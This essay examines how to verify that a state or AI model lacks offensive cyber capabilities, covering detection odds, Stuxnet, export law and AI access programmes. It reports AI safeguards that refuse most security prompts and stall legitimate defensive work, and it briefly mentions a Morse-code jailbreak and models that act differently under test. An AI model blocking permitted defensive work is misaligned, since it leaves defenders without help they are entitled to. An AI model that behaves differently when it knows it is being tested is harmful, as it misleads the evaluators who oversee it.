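# Verifying the Absence of Offensive Cyber Capabilities in States and AI Systems

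## What it takes to show that a capability is absent

An offensive cyber capability is the combination of tools, knowledge, people and access that lets a party break into, spy on or damage computer systems without permission. More than thirty states have one (Roguski, 2021, *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*). Private firms also develop attack tools, and AI developers test new models for the skills that an attack requires. Someone may need to claim or judge that this capability is absent when a government has promised to give up its attack tools, a software company says it makes only defensive products, or a developer wants to release an AI model with light safeguards on the grounds that the model is too weak to do much harm. Verification means gathering evidence, independent of the party's own word, on whether such a claim is true.

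An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in a computer system. Finding one that works proves that its owner has at least some offensive capability, but no single observation can prove that a state or AI system has none. An inspector who searches a thousand computers and finds no exploit has evidence only about those computers. An exploit may be on another computer, or the inspector may have failed to recognise it.

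AI models raise the same difficulty. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI testing, argues that behavioural tests show the minimum a model can do, but cannot establish the maximum unless the model cooperates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

### How an attack works

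An attacker first needs a way in, such as an email with an infected attachment, a compromised website, the target's wi-fi, or a USB stick plugged into the target's machine. The attacker then needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Roguski also counts user mistakes and features that work as intended but can be misused. The exploit takes advantage of the vulnerability to run the attacker's own code. The payload produces the intended effect inside the target, such as copying files, encrypting or deleting data, or interfering with machinery the computer controls. Roguski's model of a cyber weapon has only three parts (delivery, exploit and payload) because the vulnerability is on the victim's side.

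A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, or an exploit that uses such a vulnerability. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch, the exploit stops working on every patched machine. Anyone who holds a zero-day therefore has a strong reason to hide it from everyone, including inspectors.

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, had all of these pieces. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) reports that it spread through removable drives and local networks and exploited four vulnerabilities that Microsoft had not yet patched. It searched for Windows computers used to program certain Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers that run valves and motors. From those Windows computers, it rewrote the controllers' code and hid the changes from the operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) identifies the target as Iran's uranium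 enrichment plant at Natanz and describes two payloads. One raised the gas pressure inside the plant's centrifuges, and a later, simpler one changed the speed of their rotors. How Stuxnet got into the plant is less certain. Roguski writes that an employee received deceptive emails and then unknowingly carried the program in on a USB stick. Symantec suggested that a contractor or an insider may have introduced it, but called its account speculation.

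The Stuxnet files were only part of the capability. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months to build, not counting testers and managers. The team would also have needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its control equipment to test the code on. An inspector who found and deleted every copy of Stuxnet would have left the people, documents and test equipment in place.

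### Four claims that sound alike

"They cannot attack us" can mean that a party has no attack tools, that it could not soon make them, that it does not intend to use them, or that it has not used them. Any of these may be true while the others are false. A state may have many attack tools that it has never used, and a company that deleted its exploits this morning may still employ the people who wrote them. Some of these claims also make more sense for some kinds of party than for others.

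| Claim | Of a state | Of a company | Of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no tools | A fair question, but it covers every agency and network | A fair question about its code, products and machines | Makes little sense apart from what the model can produce on request |
| It could not soon make them | Seldom true where there are skilled programmers | Depends on its staff and what it can buy | The main question, and the answer can change after release |
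| It does not intend to use them | A state can declare it, and nobody can inspect it | The customers' intentions may matter more | A question about the model's tendencies, and about its users |
| It has not used them | Depends on tracing past attacks to their source | Depends on its records and its customers' | Depends on whether anyone keeps logs of its use |

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, doubt that anyone can count a state's cyber tools, because the state could in theory keep regenerating them. They think the skill of a state's operators may be easier to measure than its stock of weapons, though they see no practical way to limit skill by treaty. So even a perfect inventory that found no tools would be weak evidence that the state will have none next year.

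For an AI model, there is little difference between having offensive cyber tools and being able to make them. A model has no stockpile of exploits to inspect, so inspectors need to determine whether it can produce a working exploit on request. That ability depends on the software the model can use and on any further training it receives.

Intent is especially hard to observe. Borghard and Lonergan point out that a state that catches an intruder in its networks may be unable to tell routine spying from preparation for an attack. AI researchers similarly distinguish a model's capability from its propensity to use that capability harmfully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, notes that a system's success at a task is, by itself, little evidence of when the system will attempt it. The converse matters more for a claim of absence, because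 a model that has never attacked anything may never have had the occasion to do so.

### Verification and confidence-building

A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as advance notice of an exercise or a hotline between capitals, that reduces mistrust without proving compliance. *What does cyber arms control look like?* (Futter, 2020) lists the cyber hotline that the United States and Russia set up in 2013 among the informal kinds of arms control. The hotline may stop a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis, but it provides no evidence about what either side has on its servers. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a trial inspection of a Swiss military site, run by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, to test ways of confirming that the site held no nuclear weapons. Such an inspection may also build goodwill,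 but it counts as verification because it gathers evidence about what is at the site.

The same arrangement can provide good evidence for one claim and none for another. In 2003 Britain, France and Germany asked Iran to suspend uranium enrichment as a confidence-building measure. Seals from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, stayed on the centrifuge cascades until Iran resumed work in 2006. Seals are good evidence that nobody is running a machine. But Iran's chief negotiator later said that the country had accepted the pause only in areas where it had no technical problems, and Langner speculates that its engineers designed the plant's fine pressure controls during those years, work that the seals could not have revealed.

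The IAEA has long experience of judging absence, and it words its findings cautiously. In 2024, 137 states had in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, and it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities were absent in another 61. A 2026 EU statement to the agency's board put the figures at 75 and 63. Even the favourable conclusion is based on finding "no indications" of undeclared material and activities, in the wording of an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, so its strength depends on how good the search was.

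### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check gives a false negative when it misses a capability that exists, and a false positive when it indicates one that does not.

Malware scanning can miss offensive programs even when scanners have the files. In November 2007 somebody submitted an early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus programs. According to Langner, no antivirus company understood it at the time. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, identified it only after later versions had become famous. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes an even older program, with components from 2005, that secretly altered the results of high-precision engineering calculations. Its main file was uploaded to VirusTotal nearly a decade ago, but when SentinelLABS wrote, only one scanning engine flagged it, with limited confidence. The program's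 one known means of spreading relied on weak administrator passwords and ordinary Windows file sharing, so a search for zero-days would have found nothing there either.

In both cases the scanners had access to the file. A search can fail because the inspector never reaches the right place, or because the inspector reaches it but does not recognise what is there. The chance of finding a tool is therefore the chance of reaching it multiplied by the chance of recognising it. An inspector who reaches three quarters of the possible hiding places, and recognises four fifths of the attack tools in them, has a 60% chance of finding any given tool.

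AI testing has also missed dangerous behavior. The Singapore Consensus cites a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the model's release.

False positives are also easy to produce, because much attack code is dual-use. Security teams use it to find holes in their own networks, so an inspector who treats every exploit as a weapon will wrongly accuse many defenders. Similarly, an AI model may do well on a simplified exercise but fail against a real network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that gaps in testing can lead evaluators to overstate a system's practical ability as well as to miss it, and that they do not prove a dangerous hidden capability exists.

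The best check may still raise some false alarms. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) looked back at American officials who had wanted unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance with arms treaties. In his model, a scheme that gives more ambiguous evidence can still be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

### What a clean search is worth

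*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, had said in June 2002 that it is not, when speaking about the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If a search is more likely to find something when the weapons exist than when they do not, then finding nothing lowers the probability that they exist. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the reduction.

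Suppose inspectors search 100 states, half of which have an offensive cyber capability. The search detects a real capability 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The inspectors would then find the capability in 30 states and miss it in 20. They would also find nothing in the 50 states that lack it, so 50 of the 70 clean results would be correct. A clean result therefore raises the probability of absence from 50% to about 71%.

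Now suppose a state was 90% likely to have the capability before the search. Of 100 such states, 90 have it, and the inspectors find it in 54 and miss it in 36. They also find nothing in the ten states without it, so only ten of the 46 clean results are correct. A clean result from the same search raises the probability of absence from 10% to about 22%.

In general, if *p* is the prior probability of possession and *d* the chance of detection, then

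P(absent, given nothing found) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − d))

| Chance of detecting a real capability | Probability of absence after a clean search, if possession was 50% likely | The same, if possession was 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 59% | 14% |
| 60% | 71% | 22% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

A search that has no chance of detecting a capability provides no evidence that it is absent, however many inspectors take part. If a government is 90% sure that a capability exists, even a search with a 90% chance of detecting it would, after finding nothing, leave the odds close to even. To become 95% confident that the capability is absent, the government would need a search with a more than 99.4% chance of detecting it. Two governments that start with different levels of suspicion can also read the same inspection report, reason correctly, and still disagree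 about what to do.

False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the search flags one innocent party in five, a clean result raises the probability of absence from 50% to 67%, instead of 71%. If it flags innocent and guilty parties equally often, a clean result doesn't change the probability at all.

Repeating a search helps less than running a second, independent one. Two independent searches that each have a 60% chance of detecting a capability would together miss only 16% of real capabilities. A repeated search will probably miss more, because an inspector who failed to recognise a file the first time will probably fail again, and a storeroom that was off limits may stay off limits.

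Concealment is the biggest obstacle to treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. Stephens gives the example of looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Finding none is evidence that no bear came by, unless a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there. Nuclear inspectors have some protection against concealment because nuclear material leaves traces, whereas code need not. Iran tried to sanitise undeclared sites, but uranium particles found there helped lead the IAEA (2025) to conclude that the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

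All of this assumes a known chance of detection. The direct way to learn it is to try the check on a case where the capability is known to be present, which scientists call a positive control. An inspectorate could plant known attack tools on a practice network and count how many its staff find. For AI, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) proposes running the test on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

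How much a clean test result shows depends heavily on how often the model misbehaves. Kaur's calculations illustrate this for harmful outputs in general, not for cyberattacks. In a test of 520 independent prompts, a model that misbehaves once in a hundred prompts has a 0.5% chance of passing. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand has a 59% chance, so a clean result raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to only about 63%. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. If it can tell that it is being tested and acts differently, the detection rate from the positive control will be too high, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

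## Telling offensive code from defensive code

Attackers and defenders need much of the same code. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the model also built an exploit that could let an attacker forge certificates and host a fake website for a bank or an email provider. Anthropic was searching for flaws so that software makers could fix them, and this one has since been patched. But anyone who stole the exploit before then could have used it in an attack without modifying it.

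An inspector who finds code like this can look at what it does, how its authors built it, what it targets, and who holds it and why. Each gives some evidence, but none reliably separates attack tools from defensive ones. Lawmakers and AI companies that have tried to tell them apart have mostly judged people as well as code.

### What the code does

In *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, Herr and Rosenzweig (2015) try to distinguish offensive from defensive code by examining the program itself. They divide it into the same three parts as Roguski (propagation method, exploit and payload), a model Herr set out in *PrEP* (2014), and ask which parts have a legitimate use.

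Propagation methods nearly always have legitimate uses too. Anything that can hold or transmit data can carry malicious code, and software makers have channels for delivering code to customers' machines. Roguski recounts that the SolarWinds intruders sent infected software to their targets through the vendor's own update servers.

Exploits have legitimate uses too. Penetration testers are security staff or contractors who attack a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weak points. Like criminals, they need exploits to get in, to raise their privileges once inside, and to run code. An exploit's author writes it for particular software, so it shows which systems it works against but very little about what its user wants to do there.

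Herr and Rosenzweig use the remaining part, the payload, to tell offensive code from defensive code. They count a program as a cyber weapon only if it combines all three parts and its payload is destructive, meaning that it deletes or corrupts data, disrupts a critical service or damages equipment. They argue that a penetration tester has no use for destruction, because getting in already proves that the defences failed, and creating a new user account is enough to demonstrate it. They admit a few exceptions, such as commercial software that wipes old computers before resale, and would handle these case by case.

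One test of the model applied it to US export law, which has one control list for dual-use goods and another for munitions. Exploits would go on the dual-use list and destructive payloads on the munitions list. Propagation methods would go on neither, because they are closer to infrastructure than to goods.

Stuxnet is a weapon under this test because its payloads damaged equipment. Metasploit, an open-source framework maintained by the security company Rapid7, is harder to classify. It lets a tester choose an exploit, attach a payload, hide the result from intrusion detection systems and run it against a target. Malicious hackers also use it. Herr and Rosenzweig conclude that Metasploit is not malware, because it has no propagation method, and not a weapon, because its payloads are not destructive. Its exploits are still dual-use goods, so the US Commerce Department might still have reason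 to control the whole framework.

I doubt that a destructive payload is as clear a marker as this makes it look.

Several Metasploit payloads open a command line on the target machine. This destroys nothing, but anyone using the command line can delete files with the operating system's own commands.

The test also leaves out spying. Herr and Rosenzweig hold that stealing data with software is no more the use of a weapon than stealing paper files. They therefore exclude products such as Galileo, the surveillance system sold by the Italian company Hacking Team, even though repressive governments often use such software against dissidents. That exclusion is defensible for a munitions list, but an offensive cyber capability includes the ability to spy. An inspector who used this test would clear a state that had many spying tools and no destructive code.

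Other definitions are based on actual or intended harm. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, counts a tool as a weapon if its use, design or intended use can injure people or damage objects. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, object that definitions based on the target, the purpose and the intended damage work only after somebody has used the tool, but an inspector has to decide before then.

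### How it is built and what it targets

Reinhold and Reuter (2021) had already proposed an alternative that needs neither a past attack nor a guess about motives. They list 16 technical parameters, such as whether the software has a modular design, whether its authors tailored it to a chosen target, whether they tested it in a dedicated facility, whether a human can control its spread, and whether it has a "kill switch" that stops it. An assessor answers each with yes, no, partially or unknown. The answers feed into seven indicators, which cover:

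- how the program spreads
- how far it acts on its own
- how well its operators can control it
- what infrastructure it needs
- the quality of its means of entry
- the direct effect of its payload
- the likelihood of unintended effects

There is no score. The assessor weighs the indicators and makes a judgement, and different governments may set the threshold in different places.

Reinhold and Reuter tried the method on three known programs, using published technical analyses. It classified Stuxnet and TRITON as weapons. TRITON, which investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, could manipulate the controllers that shut the plant down safely in an emergency. It received a clear "yes" on 13 of the 16 parameters. Emotet, which spread mainly through infected email attachments and let other criminals install their own malware, received one "yes", six "partially", eight "no" and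 one "unknown". Reinhold and Reuter conclude that Emotet is not a weapon, though US authorities had described it as among the most costly and destructive malware affecting governments and companies.

The reason is that many of the parameters measure precision and control. Reinhold and Reuter adopt Sommer and Brown's older idea that a weapon is a directed force whose user can control its release and forecast its effects. Emotet spread wherever it could, so it looked more like vandalism. They think the same presumably applies to NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and destroyed data at many companies. Yet the US and British governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military. If a state's attack can fall outside the definition because its developers were careless, a state could pass inspection by deliberately making its weapons imprecise and hard to control.

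The answers also leave room for judgement. The assessment of Stuxnet gives a yes on the kill-switch parameter, but lists "no dedicated kill switch" under one indicator and a faulty built-in one under another. Some parameters, such as secure storage and dedicated test sites, concern the developer's premises and cannot be assessed from the code alone. Reinhold and Reuter present the three cases as an illustration and leave systematic validation to later work.

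The paper does not assess Metasploit, but applying its list gives a mixed result. Like TRITON, Metasploit has a modular design, regular updates that add new exploits, and a human operator who decides when to launch, but it lacks code written for a specific victim. The table compares the two approaches. Where a paper does not discuss a program, the entry gives what that paper's criteria imply.

| Program | Herr and Rosenzweig: is there a destructive payload? | Reinhold and Reuter: does it have a weapon's technical features? |
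|---|---|---|
| Metasploit, as downloaded | Not a weapon, but its exploits are dual-use | Not discussed; mixed features and no fixed target |
| Stuxnet | A weapon | A weapon |
| Emotet | Not discussed; malware, and a weapon only with a destructive payload added | Not a weapon |
| NotPetya | Not discussed; a weapon, since it destroyed data | Presumably not a weapon |

A target written into the code can be very strong evidence that the code is offensive. Stuxnet carried a description of one plant's industrial controllers and activated its payload only where it found a match. It is hard to think of a defensive reason for this restriction. TRITON's exploit worked only on certain versions of one safety controller, which is weaker evidence, because a researcher demonstrating the same flaw to the manufacturer would also write code for those versions. The lack of a target is even weaker evidence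 that code is defensive. Metasploit users supply the target's address when they run it, so an inspector who reads the code beforehand will not find a target in it.

### Why no scanner can settle the matter

Even if everybody agreed on a definition of offensive code, an inspector would still want a program that could apply it to millions of files. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) showed that no program can perfectly identify even viruses, although being a virus is a much simpler property than being offensive. Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered.

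The proof works by contradiction:

1. Assume that somebody has written a checker, D, that examines any program and always correctly outputs "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a new program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code.
3. Make CV do the opposite of what D predicts. If D outputs "virus", CV infects nothing. If D outputs "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
4. D is therefore wrong about CV whichever answer it gives, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

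Cohen showed that no checker can avoid both false alarms and missed viruses on all possible programs. A checker that is allowed false alarms can still catch every virus, for example by flagging every program.

Watching what a program does has the same problem as reading its code. A virus uses the same system services as other programs. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, though programmers use such compilers every day. To tell harmful copying from useful copying, a monitor would need information about which uses were legitimate.

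Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Formally, if *S* is a set of computable partial functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them, no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary program computes a function in *S*.

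The usual proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A perfect detector for programs that erase a disk could be used to decide this. For any program Q, someone could write a new program that runs Q in isolation, where Q cannot touch the disk, and erases the disk only if Q stops. Checking the new program with the detector would reveal whether Q stops, so no such detector can exist.

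These theorems concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so somebody could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to help with ordinary software.

### What can be proved about a particular program

Both theorems still allow proofs about individual programs. Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. If a virus always begins with the line 1234567, a scanner can refuse to run files that begin that way, but this fails once an attacker changes the line to 123456. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces Cohen's yes-or-no question with a risk assessment that an algorithm can carry out for a large class of program behaviours.

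Formal verification goes further by writing down exactly how a program should behave and proving mathematically that it behaves that way. This used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

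Fuzz testing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but it cannot cover every input. A Russian-language news report, RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, confirmed that the proofs met the specifications, so people did not have to check every line by hand. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the corrected version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

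EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. They don't cover properties that nobody specified. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify that it does.

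An inspector could use the same approach for some narrow claims. It may be possible to prove that a certain program never opens a network connection, or never writes outside its own folder. But whether a program is offensive depends on who owns the computer it acts on and what the owner has allowed, and neither fact is in the program. For example, a program might log in to a remote computer with a password and copy its files. This is routine maintenance if the owner's backup service runs it and an attack if a thief runs it with a stolen password, even though the code, the input and the computation may be identical.

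Even a scanner that was not limited by Cohen's and Rice's results, and could report everything a program would do on every input, would not solve the inspector's problem. The inspector would still need to know whether the person running the program had permission.

### Who holds it, and why

The remaining test is who holds the code. An exploit in a penetration-testing company's library is less alarming than the same exploit on a known criminal's laptop. But code is easy to copy and can pass to new holders. EternalBlue, an exploit that first belonged to the US National Security Agency, later helped NotPetya spread, and Reinhold and Reuter note that NotPetya caused economic damage in the United States itself. One organisation may also have both offensive and defensive purposes. A defence ministry has networks to protect and may also run attacks, and the same staff can use the same tools for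 either.

The purpose of someone holding the code matters more than their identity, and is harder to establish. Export officials, prosecutors and AI companies have all had to find a way to establish it.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a 1996 agreement among exporting states to control sales of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Derasat's *Why an Arms Control Pact Has Security Experts Up in Arms* counted 41 members, including the United States and most of Europe. The members agree on common lists of controlled items, and each writes them into its own export law.

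In December 2013 they added controls connected with "intrusion software". To meet the definition, software must be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also do at least one of these things:

- extract data from a computer or network-capable device, or modify system or user data
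- modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside

Herr and Rosenzweig observe that the data clause captures some of what payloads do, while the execution clause corresponds to exploits.

The members controlled the systems, equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Experts involved in the negotiations told the legal website Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems, such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies. They did not mean to restrict the exploits that security researchers use legitimately.

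The wording still covered those researchers. Penetration-testing products also generate and deliver exploits, and "technology" for developing intrusion software can include a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw, which researchers send to the software maker when they report the flaw.

The problem became acute on 20 May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to add the controls to American law. The draft expressly covered penetration-testing products that used intrusion software, and it proposed to refuse licences by default for items with zero-day capabilities. Herr and Rosenzweig explain that American law also counts disclosing controlled information to a foreign national as an export, even in a private conversation inside the United States. A security team with members from several countries might therefore have needed a licence to discuss a flaw. Software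 available to the public was generally exempt, which helped open-source projects but not companies that sold their tools or researchers who had to keep a flaw secret until a patch was ready.

The department received almost 300 comments. Google wrote that it might need thousands, or even tens of thousands, of export licences to continue its security work. Herr and Rosenzweig warned that such a rule would favour established companies and penalise researchers and independent developers. They also warned that discouraging people from reporting flaws could make software less secure. The department shelved the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the text.

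In December 2017 the members agreed to replace the broad word "operation" with "command and control" and to drop the reference to communicating with intrusion software. They exempted certain software-update tools. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", provided the information goes to those responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident. The same technical document can therefore be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker but controlled when the researcher sends it to a broker.

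The definition of intrusion software survived these changes, and Roguski quotes it from the 2019 list. The United States finally put the controls into effect in March 2022, with a licence exception for authorised cybersecurity exports. The exception covers most legitimate trade, with tighter conditions for some countries and government customers. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Similarly, the European Union's 2021 export regulation requires a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities warn the exporter that the customer may use it for repression.

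Export control officials have advantages that arms inspectors would lack. The exporter has to ask for permission, supply technical documents and name the customer, so officials do not have to find hidden code. They can refuse a sale because of the buyer even when they cannot classify the tool. Roguski also doubts that the definition could serve as the basis for an arms control treaty, because governments rely on exploits for police and intelligence work.

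### Criminal laws on hacking tools

Criminal law deals with dual-use tools by requiring proof of intent. The most influential example is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The article requires parties to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. Possession can also be an offence. In either case, the person must act "without right" and intend that somebody use the program to commit such an offence. A separate paragraph excludes tools for authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

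Germany adopted a blunter version in 2007. Section 202c of its criminal code punishes anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. The section has no express exemption for security testing, and many researchers feared that ordinary tools had become illegal. The manager of a security company, a university lecturer and a private computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible because the law did not threaten the work they described. It held that the section covers a program only if its author intended a criminal use and that intention shows outwardly, so a program's suitability for crime is not enough. Someone who obtained real malware to test a client's defences would lack the intention to prepare a crime.

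The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, closely follows the Budapest model. Its Article 11 has the same "designed or adapted primarily" wording and requirement of criminal intent, and a similar exemption for authorised testing. The main difference from the German law is that both treaties explicitly protect testers, whereas German testers depend on the court's interpretation. Under all three, a tester may still have to explain to investigators why their possession of exploits is lawful.

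Intent works as a test in a criminal trial because prosecutors can use messages, payments and victims as evidence about one person. An inspector clearing a whole organisation would need such evidence about everyone in it. The laws also do little to limit governments' own arsenals. An intelligence officer who builds an exploit under lawful authority is not acting "without right", so a state can fully enforce Article 6 and still have a large offensive capability.

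### AI companies that sort their users

AI companies face the same ambiguity whenever someone asks a model for security help. A software company's staff may ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that proves it is exploitable, and an attacker may send the same request. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) describes this as an awkward problem for security teams, whose legitimate work can resemble what the model has learned to restrict.

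OpenAI looks at the user as well as the request. A help page for its GPT-5.5 models divided security work into three levels. Anyone could use the standard model to review code and write patches. Verified defenders could also use it to analyse malware and confirm flaws. Exploit development and penetration testing required a specialised model, with stronger verification and account controls.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two tiers of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue covers work such as code review, incident response and patch validation, while Daybreak Red adds more advanced defensive tasks and offensive ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Even Blue includes finding vulnerabilities, which is how many attacks begin. OpenAI therefore allows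 some tasks that are useful to attackers and relies on approving the right people to do them.

The central condition in the rules on an OpenAI help page is that users may work only on systems and data that they own, operate or have explicit authority to test. A model cannot confirm from the code alone that a user meets this condition. For partners that use the models on behalf of customers, OpenAI lists safeguards that can include identity checks, a defined scope for each test, logging and human oversight. These can catch a false identity or help to investigate abuse afterwards, but an approved tester could still misstate who owns a server.

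OpenAI counts cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement bodies among the 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces that use Daybreak. Some organisations of these kinds also conduct offensive operations. Membership of the programme therefore shows that OpenAI accepted an applicant as a defender, but it doesn't establish that the applicant lacks offensive capabilities.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly gives approved security professionals access to its models with fewer restrictions, according to Help Net Security.

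### What sorting costs defenders

Much of the burden falls on defenders without approval. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that OpenAI's commercially available models have filters that block most cybersecurity prompts, and that Daybreak removes many of these filters. Large companies can usually document who they are and what they have permission to test. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library, or an independent researcher in another country, may find that harder. Herr and Rosenzweig had the same worry about export licences.

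Safeguards can also hinder approved users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, a model with advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced security functions first to a small group of testers and then, through Daybreak Blue, to more defenders. Accounts it considers higher risk face refusals on a broader range of requests. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they could slow, pause or stop legitimate defensive work, and might even interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when software uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

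According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests with prompts crafted to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement does not give a figure for how many legitimate requests the new safeguards block, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from recognising attackers better and how much from refusing more requests of all kinds.

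Delays matter because defenders are already short of time. By late May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed that more than 90% were real. Fixing the flaws had become a major bottleneck for maintainers. To check that a patch works, a maintainer may need to run an exploit against it, and a request for help with this is among those a cautious model is most likely to refuse.

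## Inspecting a state, and why governments refuse

Export licences and criminal trials deal with one sale or one defendant at a time, but a treaty that banned attack tools would need inspectors who could judge a whole state. No arms control treaty provides for such inspections, so the designs are only proposals, and they borrow heavily from treaties on physical weapons. *Arms Control in Cyberspace* (Maybaum and Tölle, 2016) outlines a "trust-based implementation framework" based on conventional arms control methods. *Steps towards Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* (Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2011) describes in more detail what inspectors would look for on a computer. Conventional methods created trust largely because each side could count the other's tanks and missiles, but it is much less clear what a cyber inspector would count.

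### What the inspectors would do

**Declaration.** The state would first list its cyber units, their buildings and the computers in them. Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors weigh and measure the material to check those figures. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. Cyber tools have no comparable unit, since copying an exploit a thousand times does not produce a thousand weapons. Borghard and Lonergan also point out that some tools work against only one particular system. A state could therefore declare its staff and servers accurately and still reveal little about what it can attack.

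**Access.** Next, the inspectors would visit the declared sites. Nuclear material comes from a few large, slow plants, whereas code can be written in any office with a computer. Rowe and colleagues think the difference is smaller than it looks, because serious attacks now require a lot of infrastructure for finding flaws, choosing targets and managing the operation, and this infrastructure leaves traces. They recall that UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s became suspicious of supposed food factories because the buildings had airlocks. A replica of a foreign power plant's control system would be similarly suspicious in a cyber unit, but only an attack like Stuxnet needs one. Someone writing an exploit for a web browser needs only a copy of the browser, which wouldn't arouse suspicion.

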